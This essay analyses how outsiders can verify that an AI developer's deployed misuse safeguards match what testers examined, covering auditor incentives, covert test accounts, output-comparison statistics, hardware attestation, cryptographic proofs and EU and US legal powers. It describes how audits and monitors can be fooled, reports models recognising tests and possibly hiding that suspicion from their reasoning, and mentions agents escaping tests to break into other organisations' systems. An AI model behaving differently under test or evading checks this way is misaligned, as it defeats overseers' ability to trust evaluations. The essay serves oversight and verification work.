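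Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. When the researchers had other engineers repeat the measurements, 59% of plants exceeded it. If the violations that auditors reported were all real, more than half of the plants with a passing report (52 of every 93) were over the limit.

For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent engineers to recheck some of their readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under this system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants they inspected reduced their pollution.

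The Gujarat experiment strongly supports the claim that testers' reports can be corrupted when the company being tested pays them, and it suggests a remedy. AI developers could pay into a common fund, from which a separate body would hire testers, assign them to products and pay for rechecks. The experiment doesn't show that assignment alone would be enough, because the researchers changed assignment, payment and rechecking together. It is also weak evidence of how corrupt AI testers' reports are, because those testers may be more honest than Gujarat's auditors or simply more visible.

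Safeguard tests would be harder to recheck than measurements of a chimney, which should give similar numbers each time, because two honest red teams may get different results through luck or skill. A tester could also search half-heartedly without leaving any trace. A second team can still help, as the UK institute did with GPT-5.6. A body that assigned testers could deliberately have two teams attack the same version under the same rules.

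Replacing testers regularly, as some people would, might stop them from becoming too friendly with a developer, but it would waste what repeat testers have learned about the safeguards. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that fraudulent accounts were more common in the first three years of an auditor's relationship with a company, with no sign that they became more common when the relationship was long. The study covers financial audits rather than safeguard tests, and companies that change auditors may differ in other ways from those that don't. Still, the finding is a reason to change who appoints and pays the testers before forcing experienced ones to leave.

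### Too few people to assign

A lottery among testers works only if there are enough of them. METR has about 35 employees, according to a figure Gyges cites, and not all of them evaluate models. Its team at Anthropic takes six people, or roughly one in six employees. Teams of that size at five developers would take thirty people and leave about five for all other work.

Small teams can still find weaknesses that a developer has missed. Charnock and colleagues report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. Gyges's comparison of METR's headcount with Anthropic's thousands of employees is therefore less conclusive than it seems. A tester can find a weakness without watching everyone, though checking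 every product as it changes takes many more people.

Large investigations already strain the available testers. When METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Better agents may ease the shortage of testers, but a tester who uses a developer's model to examine that developer should also disclose that dependence.

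Developers also tend to use the same outside testers. METR and SecureBio, for example, each work with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Misuse testing needs specialists who can judge whether an answer would really help someone make a pathogen or hack into a power station, and biologists cannot easily replace hackers. If only three organisations could test biology safeguards properly and all three worked regularly for the same developer, choosing one at random would change who paid for the test, but each would still depend on that developer for its other work.

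New organisations would need strong security as well as talent. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from the first half of the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. A small firm that holds working jailbreaks for several leading models would be an attractive target, and would need to pay for protection before it had earned much from testing.

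Lack of equipment can be another barrier. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods for testing how dangerous its open-weight gpt-oss models could become if an attacker retrained them. It did not ask them to repeat the experiments, because few organisations outside the major developers had the necessary infrastructure and expertise. A common fund could pay for computing power as well as staff, but it could not quickly increase the number of people who know how to use that computing power.

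Publishing more of the evidence could reduce the need for trusted testers. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards cannot develop if the public has to rely on evaluators' opaque judgment. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, for which she thinks the methods are still immature. Misuse testers have a clearer question to answer, namely whether a jailbreak gets the prohibited help, but they can safely publish less of their evidence. A second team with no stake in the first team's contract could privately check the evidence that can't be published safely.

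## Whether the deployed system matches the tested one

Even an independent tester can report only on the system it examined, which may differ from the one customers use. This left a gap in the evidence for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), experts at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that defeated the model's cyber safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration error in the version it gave the institute prevented the institute from verifying that the final safeguards worked.

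OpenAI also reports in the card that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other red-teaming campaigns. This does not answer the institute's finding, because OpenAI does not report that the launch configuration blocked the institute's jailbreak, or that anyone outside the company attacked that configuration with new methods.

OpenAI doesn't describe the error either. It may have made the supplied version weaker than the product, in which case a successful attack might have failed on the product, or stronger, in which case a failed attack might have succeeded on it.

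### What counts as a match

A deployed system matches a tested one if it has the same model version, safeguards, thresholds and interface, and if the developer treats customers' accounts the same way it treated the tester's. If any of these differ, the test result does not apply directly to the product.

The product may still be at least as robust as the tested system. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 after the institute broke its safeguards, so the launch version was probably harder to break. The safety case that Clymer and colleagues sketched allows for this, because it requires only that the product's safeguards be at least as strong as the tested ones.

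But it is much easier to verify that the deployed system matches the tested one than that it improves on it. A computer can confirm in moments that two files are identical, whereas showing that a retrained classifier is at least as good as the old one takes new red-teaming.

Developers sometimes rely on judgment instead. OpenAI generally treats its safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with a setting that uses more computing power on each answer. It tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could matter. This is a sensible way to save effort, but some of the evidence about Pro is therefore inferred from another configuration.

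### One name, many configurations

Even if nobody makes a mistake, a tester has to decide which configuration to test. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper GPT-6 models, use the safeguards OpenAI built for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, not those it built for GPT-6 Astra. A test of "GPT-6" could therefore apply to any of several sets of safeguards.

The largest differences depend on who is using the model. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with standard access completed 2.4% of tasks that involved creating a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that an attacker could use a software flaw). With Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. OpenAI also trained Astra to apply a stricter refusal boundary to accounts the company considers higher-risk, which rules out most of the dual-use cyber help that other users can get.

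A single setting can change which configuration a user gets. For example, individual members of the cyber programme who don't turn on Advanced Account Security get standard access instead of Daybreak Blue.

Protections can also depend on how a user reaches the model. OpenAI runs a monitor that looks for misbehaviour by Astra itself, but not in Chat Completions, one of its interfaces for programmers. In another interface, the monitor can review some requests but cannot link them into one conversation or pause the conversation. This monitor is not a misuse safeguard, but misuse enforcement also varies. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each user, which lets OpenAI act against one abuser without punishing the rest. The identifier is optional, so OpenAI may treat the same attacker differently depending on which company's product they use.

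Three models, three account types (standard, vetted and higher-risk) and three access routes (ChatGPT, Codex and the APIs) make 27 combinations, though OpenAI may treat some of them alike. OpenAI writes that the connection it gave GPT-5.6's private testers "mirrors product behavior", but doesn't specify which product, or whether the connection also mirrored how OpenAI treats suspicious accounts. A tester with time for only one configuration should choose the one with the weakest safeguards that a member of the public can get, because a sensible attacker would do the same.

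### Why the two can differ

The most common cause of a mismatch is error, even at careful companies. Besides the problem with GPT-5.5, OpenAI misconfigured an evaluation of Astra on a health benchmark and corrected the scores 19 days after publishing them.

Even a system that matched on the day of the test may change later. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model and the software around it. Anthropic made one such change when it loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards.

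A developer could also deliberately treat testers differently from other users. The developer would have a reason to hide this, unlike an error or a later change, so a check that relies on the developer's honesty will fail.

Finally, the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. This can happen even if the tested and deployed systems have identical files and settings, and the developer may not know about it.

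### The Volkswagen precedent

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently during tests. Regulators measured exhaust fumes in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's engine software detected the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers, and ran the emission controls fully. On the road, the software ran them less, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

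Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by using portable equipment to measure diesel cars' emissions on ordinary roads. In their 2014 study, two Volkswagens that had met the limit in the laboratory exceeded it on the road by factors of up to 35 and 20. A third car, from another manufacturer, mostly complied, so the equipment and the roads were unlikely explanations for the excess.

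The road test revealed the mismatch but not its cause. Volkswagen offered innocent technical explanations for more than a year. It admitted using the software only in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation.

An AI developer would find a similar scheme easier to run. Volkswagen had to sell its software with the car, so anyone could rent the car and measure its emissions. A hosted model stays on machines the developer controls. The developer also knows which account sends each request, so it doesn't have to infer a test from steering wheel movements, as Volkswagen's software did. It could also stop treating testers' requests differently as soon as someone asked questions.

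### Catching a developer that protects only known testers

Suppose a developer runs all its classifiers on requests from the UK institute and its contracted red-teamers, but skips the slowest classifier for everyone else. The motive is realistic, because classifiers use computing power and annoy legitimate users. The developer could publish the testers' results without any false figures. The table shows how well each available check would work if used alone.

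| Check | What it covers | Would it catch this developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Covert test accounts | The whole stack, as a customer meets it | Yes, unless the developer recognises the accounts or requests |
| Change logs and fingerprints | Whatever the developer records | No, because it can record one system and run another |
| Comparison of outputs | Mainly the model | Only if the requests trigger the safeguards |
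| Hardware attestation | Whatever runs inside the protected hardware | Yes, if that includes the safeguards, someone has read the program and customers check |
| Cryptographic proof | The model and its hidden instructions | No, unless the proof also covers the classifiers |

Covert accounts are the closest equivalent of driving the car on the road. A tester could use them as follows.

1. Write a large set of new requests that should trigger the safeguards.
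2. Divide the set at random. Send one half through the official testing connection and the other through accounts bought by people with no visible link to the tester.
3. Send both halves over the same few days, so that an update cannot explain a difference.
4. Compare the share of requests that the service blocks in each half.

If the safeguards block 95% of requests sent through the official connection and 80% of those sent from ordinary accounts, a tester needs about 75 requests in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing 95% from 93% with the same reliability would take about 2,200 requests in each group.

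A dual-use question that reliably triggers a classifier can show whether the classifier is on, even if the answer wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. This check is safer and takes less effort than searching for jailbreaks.

The main difficulty is that account enforcement reacts to repeated flagged requests, so covert accounts soon stop being treated like ordinary ones. The covert half of the test may then show more blocking than a typical customer gets, which could hide the gap the tester was looking for. Sending only a few requests from each account reduces this problem, but 2,200 requests at five per account would need 440 accounts. Covert testing of vetted access is harder still, because the tester would have to deceive the developer about its identity. Bans and other slow forms of enforcement are also hard to compare, since they appear only after repeated misuse.

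A developer can recognise a tester's requests if they resemble ones from an earlier official test. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) analyses the worst case, in which a platform recognises all of an auditor's questions and answers them with a different model from the one it gives its users. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that a provider can pass a fairness audit by altering a small number of well-chosen answers, especially if one group in the audit is small. Similarly, a developer that recognised the 100 biology requests in a safeguard test could raise its block rate from 90% to 95% by blocking five more of them.

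### Records and fingerprints

A hash, or digital fingerprint, is a short number calculated from a file. Changing a single character in the file gives a different number, and with a suitable method nobody can recover a secret file from its hash. During a test, a developer could give the tester hashes of the model's weights, the classifiers, the list of thresholds and the rules that decide which users get which safeguards. The developer would then add a dated entry to a log whenever any of these changed, so a checker could see that a classifier had changed since the test without seeing the classifier itself.

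This would deal well with later changes by an honest developer, and could catch some errors. If OpenAI and the UK institute had compared fingerprints before the final GPT-5.5 test, they might have noticed the faulty configuration sooner. (OpenAI's change log for the Astra card is a different sort of record. It lists corrections and additions to the document, not changes to the safeguards.)

A fingerprint identifies a file but doesn't show that the file is running. The developer in the example could log the full set of safeguards and still skip one for ordinary customers. A regulator with the power to demand internal records could compare the log with the machines' records of which programs they ran, and those records would be harder to falsify consistently.

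### Comparing outputs

A tester who has no access to a model's files can still use a statistical comparison to check whether two services use the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a method for people who buy access to a model from a third-party provider. The tester sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, repeating each prompt several times because a model's replies vary at random. The tester then checks whether replies from the two sources differ more than replies from the same source normally do.

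To answer it, Gao and colleagues measure the similarity k of two replies by counting the positions at which both have the same token (a word or piece of a word). They then estimate

distance = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

In this formula, a and a′ are replies from the trusted copy, b and b′ are replies from the provider, and E is the average over pairs. Suppose two replies from the same source agree at ten positions on average. If replies from different sources also agree at ten, the distance is 10 + 10 − 20 = 0. If they agree at only eight, it is 4. A small distance can arise by chance, so the tester repeatedly draws both sets of replies from the trusted copy and checks how often the distance is at least as large as the observed one. If this happens less than 5% of the time, the tester concludes that the provider is serving something different.

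With about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test detected typical alterations in a median of 77.4% of trials. The alterations included compressing the model to save memory and adding a hidden watermark to its text. The test detected the mildest compression much less often. When Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

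Honest providers also use different settings, so a difference is not proof of cheating. A dishonest provider may substitute a cheaper model for only some of the replies, which is harder to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this by ranking each reply among many from the trusted copy. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, also allows for honest differences in settings. It first adjusts for any shift that affects all the replies, then counts the replies that the claimed model would still have been very unlikely to write.

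When a provider replaced 10% of replies, *API-TAIL* detected the substitution with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of the two earlier tests never detected it in the settings where the company compared them. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its own developer to users with default settings, *API-TAIL* never detected a 10% substitution and detected a 25% substitution in only 7% of trials. Even the best of these tests could therefore miss an unannounced change from one version of a model to the next.

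*API-TAIL* also requires the weights of the claimed model, which outsiders don't have for GPT-6 or Claude. Gao and colleagues' method requires only sample replies. For a closed model, a tester could compare replies from the official testing connection with replies to an ordinary account, or this month's replies with last month's.

For misuse safeguards, the choice of prompts matters more than the choice of statistic. Gao and colleagues asked models to continue Wikipedia passages, which would rarely set off a biology classifier. The developer in the example would pass such a test, because everyone gets the same model and the missing classifier affects only requests it would have blocked. Prompts that trigger the safeguards can extend the comparison to the whole stack, but the test then has the same problems as covert accounts.

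### Hardware attestation

Some chips can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot secretly alter. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program as it loads, then signs a statement containing the fingerprint with a key that nobody can extract. Anyone who receives this statement, called an attestation, can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one they expect. Unlike an ordinary log, an attestation that passes both checks is evidence that the expected program is running.

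*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use such hardware to link a test to later use of the model. The auditor loads its test and the developer loads its encrypted model into the protected area, so neither can copy the other's secrets. The hardware runs the test and signs the result along with fingerprints of the model and the test. This record goes into a public log. When the developer later offers the model to users, the protected program checks the model's fingerprint against the log and stops if it doesn't match. Each reply comes with an attestation that connects it to the tested model and its score.

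The prototype ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter model on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed version on a graphics chip. Each token cost about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with the same protection could reduce the overhead to about five times. Users would still have to trust the company that makes the protected hardware.

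This design covers the model and the test, but attestation can also cover safeguards that run inside the protected area. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attests that a named safety filter ran before a reply went out. The system detected every simulated attempt to alter the filter, the attestation or the reply, and slowed the service by about a third.

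In the experiment, one of the filters, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content, so a reply could be harmful even with a valid attestation. The filter also ran on an outside company's service. The attestation proved that the program had consulted that service, but users had to trust the company to run the right filter.

Jin and colleagues require the filter to be open-source, so that users can calculate the expected fingerprint themselves. Publishing the filter would also let attackers study it. A developer with secret classifiers could instead let an auditor inspect them and publish only their fingerprints, but users would then have to trust the auditor.

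Someone also has to read the program that the hardware attests. Volkswagen's cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, so their fingerprints would have matched. An attested program could similarly contain an instruction to skip a classifier unless the request came from a known tester. Customers, or software acting for them, also have to check the attestations. Otherwise, the developer can run the attested program for testers and a different one for everyone else.

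*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use and finds that 15 already have a commercial technical basis. But it concludes that they are ready only if the company serving the model cooperates. Attestation is most useful for checking companies that might not cooperate, so a customer or regulator would probably have to insist on it.

### Cryptographic proof

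A developer can use a cryptographic proof to show that a particular model produced a reply, without revealing the model or relying on special hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model's weights while keeping them secret. For each reply, it then generates a proof that the committed model did the calculation. Checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the calculation.

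Producing a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated an output used to take far too long. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. The rates in *Sable* (2026) work out to about 0.02 seconds per token for a model with 32 billion. *Sable* doesn't yet keep the weights secret, so developers of closed models can't use it in its current form. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes another fast method, but its proofs include some of the model's weights.

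Many earlier systems proved the calculation for a version of the model that used whole-number arithmetic, whereas the real service used faster, approximate arithmetic. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to solve this problem for closed models. The service runs normally and records its calculations. Afterwards, a separate program proves that randomly chosen parts of the record are correct, within the small rounding errors of the real arithmetic. The commitment covers hidden instructions as well as weights, so a developer couldn't secretly give customers a different system prompt.

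Random checks make a large fraud very unlikely to succeed. If half the calculations in a group are wrong, the chance that 105 random checks all miss them is 0.5^105. Even a developer that retried 2^64 times would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting through. But at Song's default settings, a provider could get just under half of the calculations wrong and always pass. Reducing this tolerance to 10% would make the proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation. Song argues that common ways to save money, such as answering a request with a cheaper model, spoil nearly all the calculations for that reply and are therefore easy to catch. One of Song's proofs, for a very small model (0.6 billion parameters), took 450 seconds on a graphics chip, though an ordinary processor could check it in about 10 milliseconds.

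Song's first version does not cover classifiers that run outside the model, though a developer could commit to each of them separately. Someone would still have to show that the service acted on the classifier's output. Without these additions, a developer that applied its classifiers only to known testers could give every customer a valid proof, because the customers do get the right model.

### When the model recognises the test

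Attestation and cryptographic proof cannot detect a model that behaves differently under test, because the tested and deployed models are identical. Models increasingly seem to notice when they are being tested. OpenAI reports that when Apollo Research examined GPT-5.5 for deceptive behaviour, the model's writing showed clear signs that it suspected a test in 22.1% of samples. The rates for early versions of two older models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex, were 17.3% and 11.7%.

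OpenAI found a similar trend when it had newer models redo about 50,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being tested in 8.83% of them, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When several models originally did the tasks as real work, the rate was 0.75%.

These tests concerned the models' own conduct, and they don't show that a model refuses harmful requests more often when it suspects a test. If a model did, red-teamers would overestimate how well its refusal training works. The fast classifiers in OpenAI's stack are probably less exposed to this problem, since each has one narrow job. The safety reasoner may be more exposed, because it is a model that reasons in words about the conversation.

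OpenAI partly checked whether models' awareness of being tested had distorted its comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Sol, which had received 36% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. When OpenAI removed every task in which any of the three GPT models had mentioned a test, the reduction was 37%, so stated awareness seems to have made little difference. This method misses awareness that a model doesn't put into words. That may matter more for Astra, which has more control over how it writes its reasoning and so could more easily leave out a suspicion that it is being tested. When OpenAI told models how to write their reasoning, for example in alternating capitals, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, in reasoning of similar length.

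A better remedy is to make the test look like ordinary use. Covert accounts help if testers make their requests within realistic conversations instead of sending a list of obvious provocations. The developer could also compare the model's refusals in tests with its refusals of similar requests in real traffic. Outsiders would need access to that traffic to do the same.

### Watching for changes after launch

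A single test can miss a temporary lapse. If a developer switches off a classifier for one week in a year, a test on a random day has about a 2% chance of falling in that week, while weekly tests are certain to include one that does. Cheap tests are therefore valuable even if they are less thorough, because they can be run often.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitors a model by repeatedly requesting a single token and recording the probabilities the model assigns to the possible tokens. The averages change noticeably after as little as one step of further training, and the method costs about a thousandth as much as earlier ones. It works only if the provider reveals those probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) assumes only an ordinary user's access and aims to detect changes that include edits to hidden instructions.

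Both methods detect changes in how the model answers, so they could miss a new threshold on a separate classifier. To check the classifiers, a monitor could regularly send a small set of borderline requests and record which ones the service blocks. Like any other covert tester, the monitor would have to keep changing accounts.

Testing more often also produces more false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year even if the system never changed. With a rate of one in 10,000, the chance of any false alarm in a year would be under 4%, but each day's test would need more requests to detect the same change.

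Real alarms will often have innocent causes too, because developers keep improving their products. A change log is useful even though the developer writes it. If the monitor detects a change on the day the log records a new classifier, there may be little to investigate. If the log has no matching entry, the developer made a mistake or hid something, or the alarm was false. A repeat test can usually rule out a false alarm.

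Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when one of its assumptions no longer holds. Under this rule, a finding about the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol would have lapsed for ChatGPT in August 2026, when OpenAI replaced that version there. It would not necessarily have lapsed for Codex.

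## Legal powers to inspect, test and demand records

Most of the checks described so far need the developer's cooperation. Laws can compel it, but they differ in what they let officials demand.

Suppose an official learns in December that someone with an ordinary account got a chatbot's help with a toxin on September 14. The developer says its biology classifier covers all ordinary accounts. The official wants to know whether the classifier was running that day.

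Five legal powers could help. A power to require incident reports may let the official hear of the case sooner, but the developer writes the report. A power to demand documents gives access to records such as the log of changes to the classifier or engineers' messages about an outage. A power to test shows how the product behaves now, which is weak evidence of how it behaved in September. A power to enter the company, or to place staff there, lets officials find records they would not have known to request. Someone already inside in September could also have checked the classifier then. A penalty for false statements gives the developer a reason to answer honestly, which matters most when the official can't check the answer.

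### Documents and access under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission compulsory powers over developers of general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude. The Commission has been able to use these powers, through its AI Office, since August 2, 2026.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documentation that the Act obliges developers to keep, along with "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The Commission doesn't have to wait for an incident or show that it suspects a violation. It may also demand information when its scientific panel of independent experts has given good reasons for needing it. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

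The European Commission's *Article 92* sets narrower conditions for testing. After consulting a board of member state representatives, the AI Office may evaluate a model to assess compliance if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can request access through an API (an interface that lets programs send requests to a model) or by other technical means, "including source code", and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

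The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a binding set of detailed rules from July, lets inspectors ask for a model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while they use it. They can get every level of access that the developer's own employees have, whereas API access alone would give them little more than a paying customer has. The developer must not impose technical constraints that seriously hinder the evaluation.

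The Commission may also require the developer to turn off logging that would record what the inspectors do. This would make it harder for the developer to recognise the inspectors' requests and apply safeguards only to those. But the developer still knows which connection it gave the inspectors, so they would also need covert accounts.

The rules do not clearly cover safeguards that run outside the model. They refer to "elements" of the model and to its hosting infrastructure, and a developer could argue that a separate classifier on another machine is neither. The Commission could reply that it cannot evaluate the risks of a model on the market without seeing its safeguards. Article 91 avoids most of this problem because it lets the Commission demand any information necessary to assess compliance.

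Unlike the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the AI Act does not let the Commission enter a model developer's offices. Employee-level access to the developer's computer systems may be nearly as good as an office inspection for finding out which programs ran, but it is less useful for finding out why someone switched a program off.

The European Commission could therefore demand the change log, the classifier's settings and the service's records for September 14. If the developer gave a false answer, it could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An engineer who remembers an outage could report it with protection under the EU's whistleblower directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act. The Commission has five years, until September 2031, to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts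 the five-year period, up to a total of ten years plus any time a case spends in court.

The records may not last as long. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice have committed to keeping an up-to-date description of their safety measures, but a description that is accurate for the autumn overall may omit an outage on one afternoon. Articles 91 and 92 don't require a developer to log its deployed configuration each day, and without such a log the official might be unable to answer the question.

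### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first prominent use of these powers concerns AI agents that escaped from tests, not misuse safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on December 6 that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. It asked for more detail about how their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and whether any of those organisations were in the EU. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

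No formal proceedings were open at that point, though headlines since October had described the companies as under investigation. This has little effect on access, because the July rules let the European Commission demand documents and test models before it opens proceedings. In urgent cases it can also keep a model off the market if it finds, on first examination, that the developer broke the law and that there is a risk of serious damage.

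Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers the lab incidents (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026; Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the companies could argue that this exemption covers an escape during an internal test.

The opposing argument relies on Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may arise from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources similarly said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

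Exempting everything before release would leave the word "development" in Article 55 with very little effect, while applying Article 55 to every internal experiment would leave the exemption with very little effect. A compromise would apply the duty to models that are on the market or later reach it, and exempt those that never do. The exemption also has an exception for "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act uses that term for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape poorly.

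The dispute matters less for misuse safeguards, because a product that customers can use is already on the market. Developers of the most capable models must also document their adversarial testing, and the Commission can demand that documentation. A broad exemption would mainly protect records of versions that a company tested but never released, such as the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that rarely refused SecureBio's requests.

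### Review by invitation in the United States

No federal law in the United States specifically requires developers to let officials inspect their misuse safeguards. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a voluntary review. Under the order, the National Security Agency runs a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with the government. The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence or permit.

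The review is poorly suited to checking misuse safeguards. Its benchmarks measure hacking ability, not the strength of safeguards, and they don't cover biology. The 30-day period also comes before release to selected partners, when the developer may not have finished the safeguards for the general public.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the order as voluntary in form but noted that it creates considerable institutional machinery. According to Fortune (2026), the White House went over the resulting framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August but did not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether participating developers agree to hand over any records of their safeguards.

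The word "voluntary" also understates the government's influence. A developer that remembers June's export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 will probably cooperate when officials ask. But this influence is strongest when the government is deciding whether a product may be sold. It doesn't give officials a right to see logs from a few months earlier, and the developer can decide how much to hand over.

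The newest federal commitments are also voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to deadlines with the White House's Super Intelligence (SI) Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

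Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the agreement behind these dates "nonbinding". Stan adds that the companies have no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31. Each company also hires its own auditor, which is the weakness that the Gujarat pollution experiment exposed.

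Older federal laws give officials some powers, though Congress did not write those laws for AI safeguards. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even if the person was not required to answer. A developer that joins the voluntary review can therefore refuse to discuss September 14, but it risks prosecution if it lies about it.

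The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can compel companies to produce documents when it investigates deceptive claims. It sent OpenAI such a demand in 2023 over other matters. If a developer advertised a safeguard that it had switched off, the commission might obtain the logs. But it would first need a reason to treat the problem as consumer deception, and the case could take years.

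### What the bills in Congress would add

Members of Congress have proposed much stronger powers but enacted none of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation programme for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who examines the models | Main difference from the others | Status on December 4, 2026 |
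|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Revised bill from Lori Trahan |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release | Bill from Senator Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards before internal or external use | Discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |

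The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that draft lists independent verification organisations among its defined terms. In July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill with "audits and transparency reports" (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the bill also required incident reports and ongoing assessments, and that its duties depended on the developer's size. Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsored that version, has since revised it, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new one.

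An auditor from an independent organisation might visit once a year and have to work out from records which safeguards were running in September. Under the MONITOR Act, an approval could specify which safeguards the developer must run, so officials would know which ones should have been live on September 14, but would still need evidence that they were.

The SAFE AI Act would help most with this question, because an evaluator already working inside the company could check the classifier on the day. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also lists mandatory incident reports, civil penalties, and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. However, inside evaluators are useful only if they can see the systems that serve customers, because an evaluator who spends all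 day testing the next model could miss an outage in the current one.

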